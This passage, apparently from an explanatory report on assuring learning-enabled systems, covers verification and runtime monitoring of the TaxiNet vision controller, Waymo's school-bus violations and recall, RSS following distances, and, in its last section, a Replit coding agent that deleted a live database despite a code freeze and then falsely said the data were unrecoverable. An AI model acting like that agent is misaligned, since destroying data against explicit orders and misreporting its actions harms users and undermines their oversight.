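This required a good deal of simplification. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) notes that the researchers had to shrink the pictures and replace their original generator with a smaller imitation. The TaxiNet version was tiny too, with 32 ReLU units according to *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020). It used this steering rule, with the heading error θ in degrees:

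> steering angle = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

The researchers divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated picture could cause. The aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second and has 5 metres between its front and back wheels, so for small angles it moves roughly like this in one second:

> new p = p + 5 sin θ
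>
> new θ = θ + steering angle

In one cell, p is between 4.98 and 5.16 metres and θ is between 0 and 0.47 degrees. If the verifier finds steering angles between −4.5 and −3 degrees for this cell, then a second later p must be between 4.98 and 5.20 metres, and θ between −4.5 and −2.5 degrees. These ranges form a rectangle that overlaps 10 cells, and the aircraft must be in one of them. Repeating the calculation for every cell gives a map of all possible moves between cells. A starting cell is safe if no chain of moves from it takes the aircraft more than 10 metres from the line, which would put it off the runway.

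The method showed that the aircraft was safe from any starting position on the runway as long as its initial heading error was reasonably small. If the error was below 10 degrees, the aircraft reached a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stayed there. When the aircraft started near the edge with its nose pointing outwards, the method could not determine whether it was safe, and in most of those cases the aircraft probably has no time to turn.

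These results hold only for generated pictures. To measure how closely the generator can match the training pictures, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest picture the generator can produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is reassuring about the 200 metres they used, but the measurement does not cover conditions missing from the training pictures.

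### A table of errors in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did without pictures in the proof itself. They ran a full-sized TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted its mistakes. They sorted headings into three classes, with these results:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
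|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers five positions across the taxiway. The two tables replace the camera and the network. The tables and simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the line.

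The shortest route off the taxiway takes three moves, and the published tables are enough to work it out. An aircraft that is centred and pointing straight ahead turns right by mistake with probability 0.266. It then fails to correct its course with probability 0.199, which takes it to the outer right position, and fails again with probability 0.172:

> 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.009

The equivalent route on the left is so unlikely that it barely changes the total of 0.9 per cent. That total would be alarming for a real aircraft making three moves, but it comes from a crude model with five positions and three headings.

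The researchers also tested a guard inside the network. They had found patterns in the network's unit values that tended to accompany large errors, and the guard rejected any image that produced one of these patterns. With the guard, the same three-move calculation gives about 0.4 per cent.

The calculation is exact, but it uses tables that are estimates. Only 1,027 of the images show the aircraft in the two outer positions, where a mistake matters most. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to calculate how far this uncertainty could shift the result, but in two hours it could handle only runs as short as the one above. The method also assumes that the images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service.

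### What each method can guarantee

The three studies used different versions of the network and different requirements, so their percentages are not comparable. Their guarantees are.

| | Simulator search | Generated pictures | Table of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Within 1.5 m of the line after 10 seconds | Within 10 m, and settling near the line | Within 8 m, and never turned more than 35° |
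| Conditions | Daylight hours, rain, six types of cloud, 2,000 m of runway | One 200 m stretch | Whatever Boeing's images contain |
| Certain | Each failure found does occur in the simulator | No generated picture can steer the aircraft off the runway from a safe cell | The probability follows from the tables |
| Estimated | How often failures occur | How well the generator matches the camera | The tables |

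The simulator search found the problem with the afternoon shadow. The proof with generated pictures could not have found a problem with shadows or crossings that were missing from its training pictures. In the table of errors, a shadow would only have made the network slightly less accurate on average, without showing that the errors all came on sunny afternoons. But the search cannot rule out failures it did not find, whereas the proof rules out every failure within its narrow range. It would make sense to search first and then train the generator on the conditions that caused trouble.

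Katz and colleagues also left random noise in the pixels for later work. *SAVER* (2024) added heavy noise to every picture and started the aircraft 5 metres from the line. The probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the line after 100 metres of taxiing was below the required 90 per cent.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a follow-up to the error-table study, instead assumes that the network could give any estimate and calculates which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Engineers can use the result as a requirement for training or as a monitor during operation.

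### Monitors that slow or stop the aircraft

Collins Aerospace and its partners left the network unproved and put a Simplex-style system around it. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors. Three of them estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up GPS speed measurements to track the aircraft's sideways movement. It is the preferred source.
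- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge detection. It takes over when GPS is missing or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and is used only when the other two are unavailable.

The fourth checks whether the current picture resembles the network's training pictures, which helps the system decide when normal taxiing can resume.

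A selector picks the most reliable position estimate. Another component predicts where the aircraft would stop and orders it to continue, slow down or halt. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

Slowing down is useful because stopping distance is proportional to the square of the speed. If the brakes can slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 12.5 metres to stop from 5 metres per second, but only about 3 metres from half that speed. At 10 degrees to the line, it would move 2.2 metres sideways while stopping from the higher speed and 0.5 metres from the lower one. Slowing down also gives the network more time to produce a better estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on an active runway.

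The team deliberately used badly trained networks to test the system in the simulator. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes trials of tools from several teams on a small test aircraft. The tools detected when the camera feed became noisy or obscured and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. They also detected an obstacle and steered around it.

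Neither account gives a detection rate or a count of needless stops, although Cofer lists reducing such stops as a goal. The trials therefore show that the design can work, but not how often it does. Păsăreanu and colleagues' tables allow a rough calculation for their guard, which rejected 34 per cent of the images whose heading the network misclassified and 11 per cent of those it classified correctly. The guard was designed to catch errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees, so these figures may slightly understate its performance.

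The position monitors have a big advantage over such a guard because they measure the aircraft's position with instruments other than the camera. False GPS signals could cause errors in the preferred monitor, but a shadow on the runway does not affect GPS. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor that is simpler to verify than the network. They can for the centreline, but satellite signals cannot detect an obstacle on the runway or paramedics on a lawn, so a monitor for those may need a camera and a learned component too.

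### Recognising an unfamiliar picture

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs needs a way to score how strange a picture is. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos lists several methods, which his group evaluated on airport images, among others. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The network learns only from the training pictures, so it usually rebuilds similar ones well and strange ones badly. The score is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture.

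The next step, conformal anomaly detection, turns the score into a probability. The monitor compares it with the scores of n ordinary pictures that the engineers set aside beforehand. If k of those are at least as strange as the new picture, then:

> probability = ( k + 1 ) / ( n + 1 )

If 4 of 999 ordinary pictures are at least as strange as the new one, the result is 0.005. If the monitor raises an alarm at 0.01 or below, at most 1 per cent of ordinary pictures will trigger it. At one picture a second, that can still mean a false alarm about every 100 seconds, so practical monitors combine evidence from several pictures.

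This guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit missed detections. TaxiNet can make an error on a picture that looks ordinary overall, and it doesn't necessarily make one on a strange picture.

### Errors that last for many frames

Suppose an aircraft's camera takes one picture a second, and 1 per cent of the pictures are bad, meaning they would make the aircraft steer the wrong way. A monitor checks the pictures but misses 5 per cent of the bad ones. The aircraft stops safely as soon as the monitor flags a bad picture, but leaves the runway if four pictures in a row are bad and the monitor misses them all.

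If every frame is independent of the others, the probability that a given frame is bad and missed is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. For four in a row it is:

> 0.0005⁴ ≈ 0.00000000000006

At 3,600 frames an hour, that is one departure from the runway in about 4.4 billion hours, which would meet even the strictest aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

Now suppose that bad frames come in episodes of 10 seconds. There are still 36 bad frames an hour, but they form 3.6 episodes, each long enough to take the aircraft off the runway. If the monitor misses each frame independently, it misses the first four with probability 0.05⁴. But the frames in an episode look much alike, so a monitor that misses the first may well miss the rest. If it always does, it misses the first four with probability 0.05.

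| Bad frames | Monitor's misses | One departure in about |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | 4.4 billion hours |
| In 10-second episodes | Independent | 44,000 hours |
| In 10-second episodes | The same throughout an episode | 5.6 hours |

The network's error rate and the monitor's detection rate are the same in every row, so a test that counts single pictures cannot distinguish these cases, however many pictures it includes.

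TaxiNet's known failures are much closer to the last row. Its performance was poor from about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along the runway, a distance that takes an aircraft 30 seconds to cover at 5 metres a second. The shadow is in view for hours. Păsăreanu and colleagues' guard has the same difficulty, because when it rejects a picture, the system takes another, up to ten times. If 17.9 per cent of pictures fail independently, all ten fail only about three times in 100 million. But retaking the picture will not help if the lens is dirty.

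### Dirt on the lens and two networks

Researchers at NASA and Boeing have tried monitors that look for errors lasting several seconds. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, include an alarm for large heading errors that persist for more than 10 seconds. In slightly simplified form, the rule is:

> G ( | θ | > 10 → F≤10 | θ | ≤ 8 )

Ignoring brief errors makes sense because the controller can correct them. But at 5 metres a second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds, so this alarm alone could come too late. If θ is the network's estimate, the alarm also fails whenever that estimate is wrongly zero. He and colleagues allow for this by letting the monitor use other sensors too.

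*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) examines what happens when dirt covers part of the lens. One network performed very well with dirt in most places but failed when it covered a few critical spots. A second network was less accurate overall but less sensitive to dirt. The paper's monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in a critical spot, and to a trusted fallback if neither network is adequate.

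Switching back and forth between two networks could make the aircraft swerve. One of He and Schumann's example rules therefore permits a switch only if the picture has been blurred for at least 10 seconds and the second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. In the longer version of the paper, they also phase the change in gradually. These delays make the steering smoother but leave a badly performing network in control for longer.

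### Vision-based proof in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has mostly tried to improve the generator that stands in for the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the generator's extra random inputs, which can produce variations that no real camera would show. The new generator produces exactly one picture for each state, and its training emphasises the parts of the picture that affect steering. This makes the analysis more precise, but it has to account for changes in light in some other way. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps randomness in the model.

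Another approach uses perception contracts, which limit how far an estimate may be from the truth in each situation. Engineers prove that the aircraft is safe if the contract holds, and use data to test whether the network meets it. Mitra and colleagues describe how researchers used contracts to find the light levels and sun angles in which an automated landing system is safe. If the system fails under a wide range of conditions, the researchers narrow the range and try again. This produces a list of conditions that an operator can check before a landing, which is more useful than an average error rate. The safety proof still depends on how well the contract has been tested.

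*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) presents a landing network that also estimates its own uncertainty. These estimates match its actual errors well, so a monitor can use them to detect faults. That match, too, was measured on test images and may not hold in conditions those images don't cover.

Proofs that cover a whole vision-based system remain uncommon. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies of closed-loop safety handle camera images directly. Meanwhile, Boeing (2025) reported its first tests of a system that can taxi an aircraft automatically from digital instructions, and called them a stepping stone to a more realistic and complex airport. Such an airport will have more crossings, vehicles and markings, and any vision system used there will need evidence that covers them.

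## Driverless cars that passed stopped school buses

TaxiNet left the runway because its network misinterpreted the image. In autumn 2025, robotaxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children were getting on or off. Nobody has reported an attack or a broken part.

The cars broke a clear rule of American traffic law. When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a sign that swings out from the side of the bus) extended, other drivers must stop and wait until the signals go off. On an undivided road, this usually applies to traffic in both directions.

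### Nineteen violations in one school district

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Waymo in October 2025 after a news report from Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

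In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses had been recording Waymo's driverless cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district's lawyers, reports 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one recording, a Waymo drives on while a student who has just crossed in front of it is still in the road.

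The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during the hours when school buses run. Waymo declined, saying its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that an update was in place. However, Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which makes these violations weaker evidence against the update.

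### A courtesy that overrode the law

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the behaviour to a feature that keeps its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on to clear the path.

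The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025. That release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car as blocking a bus, and the car moved when it should have stayed where it was. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and between 5 and 17 November they updated all 3,067 affected cars. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the defect and no collisions.

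Making way for a bus that is waiting to pull out is courteous, and better prediction is normally an improvement. Combining them caused harm because there was no firm rule about which duty comes first.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

In December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses for a test, but at least two more violations followed. By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

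*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, describes one such incident. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo met a bus picking up students on the opposite side of an undivided street. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from an office: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus during the same stop.

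This fault differed from the one Waymo had described in the recall. The car behaved correctly until it received a false answer, so the incident was partly a failure of data integrity in the broad sense, with a person as the faulty source. It also raises the design question of whether a remote assistant's answer alone should be enough to send a car past a bus it had already stopped for. A month earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what criteria the car and the remote assistants use to decide that a car may go past. The accident investigators have not yet determined a probable cause. When they began in January 2026, they expected to need 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

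### What the counts show

The published counts are hard to compare. The Atlanta figure comes from *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

| Counted by | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Austin school district | Start of school year to 20 November 2025 | 19 violations |
| Waymo | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations linked to the defect |
| Austin school district | Start of school year to mid-January 2026 | 24 violations |
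| Atlanta public schools | May 2025 to late January 2026 | 9 violations |

The districts count every incident their cameras recorded, whatever the cause. Waymo counts only the citations it attributes to one defect. NHTSA has its own total but treats it as confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

NHTSA has disclosed that most of the incidents it knows of happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. In November 2026 it therefore opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem, covering 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations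 is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation. The query does not mean NHTSA has found that the update failed, and some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports two more recalls on 19 November, neither of them about school buses. One concerns cars that enter closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer. California had already barred Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into active construction zones.

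### A safe following distance

The best-known attempt to prove something about a car's behaviour in traffic is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) try to prove that a car will never cause a collision. They don't try to prove that it will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot escape if the cars around it close in.

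They begin with five rules of common sense. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others have not given it. A driver should also be careful where the view is limited, and avoid any crash that can be avoided without causing another. Each rule then has to become mathematics. For one car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

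> d = v₁·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + ( v₁ + a·ρ )² / ( 2b ) − v₂² / ( 2B )

If the result is negative, d is zero. The sample values of the last four terms below come from *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the theory for logicians. The speeds are about 34 miles an hour, just under the limit on the street where the Waymo passed the bus in January.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
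| v₁ | Speed of the car behind | 15 m/s |
| v₂ | Speed of the car in front | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time, the longest the car behind may take to start braking | 0.3 s |
| a | The most the car behind might accelerate during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | The braking that the car behind is then sure to achieve | 4 m/s² |
| B | The hardest braking expected from the car in front | 8 m/s² |

The car behind travels 4.5 metres during its response time, plus 0.09 metres if it is accelerating. It needs another 30.4 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 14.1 metres, so the safe gap is about 21 metres.

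RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. Within the response time, the car behind must begin to brake at b or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This prevents a collision even in the worst case, in which the car in front brakes at B and the car behind accelerates at a for the whole response time. After the response time, the car in front loses speed faster. If the two speeds are ever equal, the car behind is faster from then until it stops, so the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it above zero at both moments. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so it covers the whole journey.

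The formula serves the same purpose as the set of recoverable states for the F-16. Hasuo suggests using it the same way, in a Simplex architecture with an RSS check as the monitor and the prescribed braking as the backup.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof that cars obeying the rule do not collide along the lane. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, and it carries over from the model to working Python code. If a model has not been proved, failures found by testing its code can also be traced back to the model.

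### When the assumptions fail

The safe gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Suppose a car follows at 21 metres, which is safe with the values above.

| What differs | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 m |
| The car in front brakes at 10 m/s² | 24 m |
| The road is wet and the car behind manages only 3 m/s² | 31 m |
| The car in front stops dead | 35 m |

False sensor data can also invalidate the result. If the car measures a gap of 21 metres but the true gap is 19, in the worst case it hits the stationary car ahead at about 4 metres a second.

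Setting B very high as a precaution would amount to treating every car ahead as already stopped, and a car that drove that way would obstruct traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. Drivers, human or machine, could then rely on those assumptions about others, and anyone who broke them would be responsible for the crash. This makes blame much easier to assign, but somebody still has to decide how hard an ordinary driver may be expected to brake.

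### The rule that RSS does not contain

On 12 January, the Waymo and the bus were on opposite sides of the street with an empty lane's width between them. If the car kept a safe distance from everything on the road, it could have obeyed RSS and still broken Texas law.

The RSS rule about limited visibility could require a car to slow down beside a stopped school bus, because a child might step out from behind it. But the law requires the car to stop, even when the driver has a clear view of an empty road. Lawmakers chose a simple rule that protects children without relying on each driver's judgement of the risk. If a system's behaviour is derived only from avoiding collisions, nothing in it requires the car to follow that rule.

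The duty to stop has to be added as a rule in its own right. Unlike the delivery drone's encounter with the paramedics, this is a situation that somebody did write down, and the rule is short enough to put into the notation used for the battery rule:

> G ( ( undivided road ∧ bus stopped ∧ signals on ) → ¬ passing )

The sign ¬ means "not". Expressing real statutes in logic takes more than this. Texas, for example, allows a driver to proceed if the bus driver signals them to, so a driverless car would have to interpret a wave of the hand.

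A proof based on this formula could have helped prevent the violations caused by the defect in the recall, but only with the right model. If an analyst had modelled Waymo's planning software and let the prediction of the bus driver's intent take any value at any moment, a model checker would have found a case in which the car predicts that the driver wants to move and drives on to make room. If the analyst had assumed that the predictions were always correct, the model might have satisfied the formula. The A330's designers faced a similar choice about how a faulty sensor might behave.

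The formula would not have helped on 12 January. The car has to get the value of "signals on" from a camera, a remote assistant or both, and after the assistant's answer it could treat that value as false. It would then have broken the rule even though it had complied according to its own information. A proof that the car obeys the rule would also have to assume that the car registers the signals whenever a bus has them on. That assumption is easy to test, and the incident shows that it was false.

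### Traffic law in logic

Researchers have translated several parts of traffic law into formulas. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, mention highway rules written for the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, rules for junctions without signals, and a system that checks a car's planned manoeuvres against temporal-logic rules as it drives. They note that the language used for such rules must be able to express "for every vehicle" and "at every roundabout", because nobody can list in advance all those a car will meet.

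*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses deontic logic, which distinguishes what an agent must do from what it may do. This suits traffic, because much of driving well is knowing what is permitted. RSS is a set of equations about motion, with no logical form from which to work out what its rules imply together. *Algorithmic Ethics* expresses RSS in logical form but does not cover general traffic law.

This kind of approach might have exposed the conflict in Waymo's software on paper. The engineers would have written the two features as an obligation to stay still for a school bus and an obligation to move if the car is blocking one. A car cannot do both when its software classifies it as blocking a stopped school bus, so the engineers would have had to state which obligation takes priority.

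Other parts of the law are hard to translate into formal rules because their terms have no fixed meaning, such as the "reasonable care" a driver owes other people. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as careful is open to interpretation, follows social norms that change over time, and becomes clearer only as courts rule on past accidents. RSS replaces "reasonable" with values for ρ, a, b and B. This makes a proof possible, but the result is one interpretation of the law, and a court could reject it.

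In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and the company's model estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised appropriate caution, given that children and a crossing guard were nearby.

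Waymo's comparison starts from the moment the child appeared, so it leaves out whether the car was being cautious enough before then. With a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 5.9 metres to stop from 17 miles an hour and 2.6 metres from 10. A formula can give the speed at which a car could stop for a child who appears at a given distance, but it takes judgement to decide how near to a parked car, and on which streets, a reasonable driver would expect a child to appear.

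### Britain's careful and competent driver

A standard of this kind is central to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Ministers may authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

The Act requires ministers to set out the standard in a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer with those cars than without them. The government began gathering evidence for the principles in June 2025, when it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

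The phrase "careful and competent" sets a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Five human drivers passed the bus in Austin along with the Waymo, but a careful and competent driver would have waited. A test based on an acceptably low risk, by contrast, does not require a car to obey every rule every time. Either a proof or a long driving record could help a car meet that test.

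### Two hundred and seventy-five million miles

How long would that record have to be? Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out an answer in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car is exactly as dangerous, so that the chance of a death in any one mile is p = 0.0000000109. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then:

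> ( 1 − p )ⁿ ≈ e^(−p·n)

To be 95 per cent confident that the car is safer than this, we need a record that such a car would achieve by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

> e^(−p·n) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred during the test, that distance would rise to about 435 million miles, and with two deaths to about 578 million.

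Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate only 30 million miles for the same comparison. They assume a human fatality rate about three times as high, and they use the average distance between deaths without multiplying it by three, as 95 per cent confidence requires. Demonstrating their more demanding target, a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, would take 30 billion miles. They also argue that the count must start again whenever engineers change the planning software.

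Taken literally, that is too strict, because a small correction does not make earlier experience worthless. But the school-bus defect supports the underlying worry that a software change can introduce a fault despite a long driving record. Waymo's cars passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, and the release that made them drive past stopped school buses came out the following month.

### A good record and a broken rule

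If Waymo's cars had continued at two million miles a week, they would have reached about 240 million miles by early December 2026, and a growing fleet would have gone further. That is close to the mileage at which Kalra and Paddock's calculation becomes informative about deaths, though the record includes fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Whether to count such a death against the Waymo depends on who was responsible, which a simple fatality rate does not measure.

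Less serious crashes happen more often, so they give firmer results sooner. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found that the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is good evidence that the cars crash less, but it comes from the company, depends on estimates of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, and describes older software.

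Crash statistics also leave out the school bus violations. None of the incidents in the recall filing led to a collision, so the cars could pass a stopped school bus every day without affecting the comparison. A low crash rate is therefore compatible with repeated violations.

Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and noted that the Austin district used to record more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. Comparing the two violation rates requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each meet a school bus. At 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year. Their rate was better than the human one only if they made up more than about one in 185 of the vehicles that met Austin's buses. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but that figure is for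 the whole country. NHTSA has asked the company how many times each car has encountered a stopped school bus.

Even if the driverless cars passed stopped school buses less often than human drivers do, that would not be enough to show that they behave appropriately. All 3,067 cars had the same defect, whereas a human driver who passes a bus makes one mistake in one place. However, engineers can correct every car within two weeks if they have understood the cause.

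### Simulation or proof

Testing on real roads takes too long and exposes people to the failures it is meant to find, so companies also test in simulation. Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a whole autonomous system. They developed this view in earlier work with Assaf Marron. Joseph Sifakis's support for it is significant because he shared the Turing Award for helping to invent model checking.

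They argue in part that a proof about a fixed set of components does not extend easily to traffic, where vehicles constantly arrive and leave, and that no general verification method can exist for many systems whose size varies. Cars that are safe individually can also fail together. For example, if four cars reach a four-way stop at the same moment and each strictly gives way to the next, they will all wait forever. Finally, as with TaxiNet, nobody can fully specify the network that interprets a driverless car's camera images.

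Sifakis and Harel are just as critical of common practice in simulation. They reject the idea that a low accident rate per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, because some miles test a car much harder than others. They want a guided search for risky situations, like the simulator search that exposed TaxiNet's trouble with shadows. To save effort, engineers could group situations that ought to give the same result and test one from each group. But nobody has a complete list of requirements and situations, so it is unclear how to measure the coverage of such tests.

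Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that a simulator can be relied on so heavily. Other drivers react to what the car does, so a simulator that predicts accidents accurately for one version of the software may fail for the next if the new version behaves oddly and confuses people in a way nobody modelled. Waymo's recall suggests similar caution about testing in general. The company successfully validated its update before installing it, but most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened afterwards.

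Hasuo supports formal methods but accepts much of the criticism of them. Proving that a complete driving system obeys RSS is hard because the system contains learned components and numerical optimisation, and an enormous number of driving situations need a rule. Hasuo replies that a Simplex architecture removes the first problem, and that even a partial list of rules protects the car in the situations it covers. The list can only grow, because the proof of a rule remains valid as others are added.

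The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Sifakis and Harel recommend trusted monitors. They also accept proofs about parts of a car, such as its collision avoidance, and proofs that assume the learned components are correct. But they deny that such proofs amount to a guarantee for the whole system in traffic.

The school-bus rule seems a good place to combine the methods. A small, formally verified monitor could prevent the car from passing while it detects active signals, even if the planning software concludes that the car is in the way. That would have stopped the behaviour in the recall filing, as long as the cars detected the signals. To prevent the January incident as well, the monitor would have to overrule a remote assistant who says there is no bus. A car that mistook a roadside sign for a stop arm could then block a street until somebody came to move it. Formal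 proof cannot establish how often that would happen, but tests on a few thousand simulated streets and a school term of supervised driving could give a useful estimate.

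## An AI agent that deleted a company's database

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can operate, such as a database or an email account. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database after its user had ordered a halt to all changes. Like the cars that passed stopped school buses, the agent broke a plain rule though no one had attacked it.

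### Nine days on Replit

The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app for its members. By the eighth day, according to Tom's Hardware, he was complaining of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data".

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software or its data. According to his company's account on SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the database, which held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles.

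When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had panicked after its database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. It also told him that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reports that this was false and that he recovered the data himself. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes.

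Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The lasting damage was modest. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin later described the project as a demonstration app, though he put the loss at about 100 hours of work.

### The agent's explanation as evidence

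The agent's confession, the most quoted part of the story, is weak evidence. The agent said it had destroyed months of work, but the project was nine days old and the data were recoverable. A language model generates an account of its own actions in the same way as any other text, so its claim that it "panicked" may have nothing to do with why it ran the commands.

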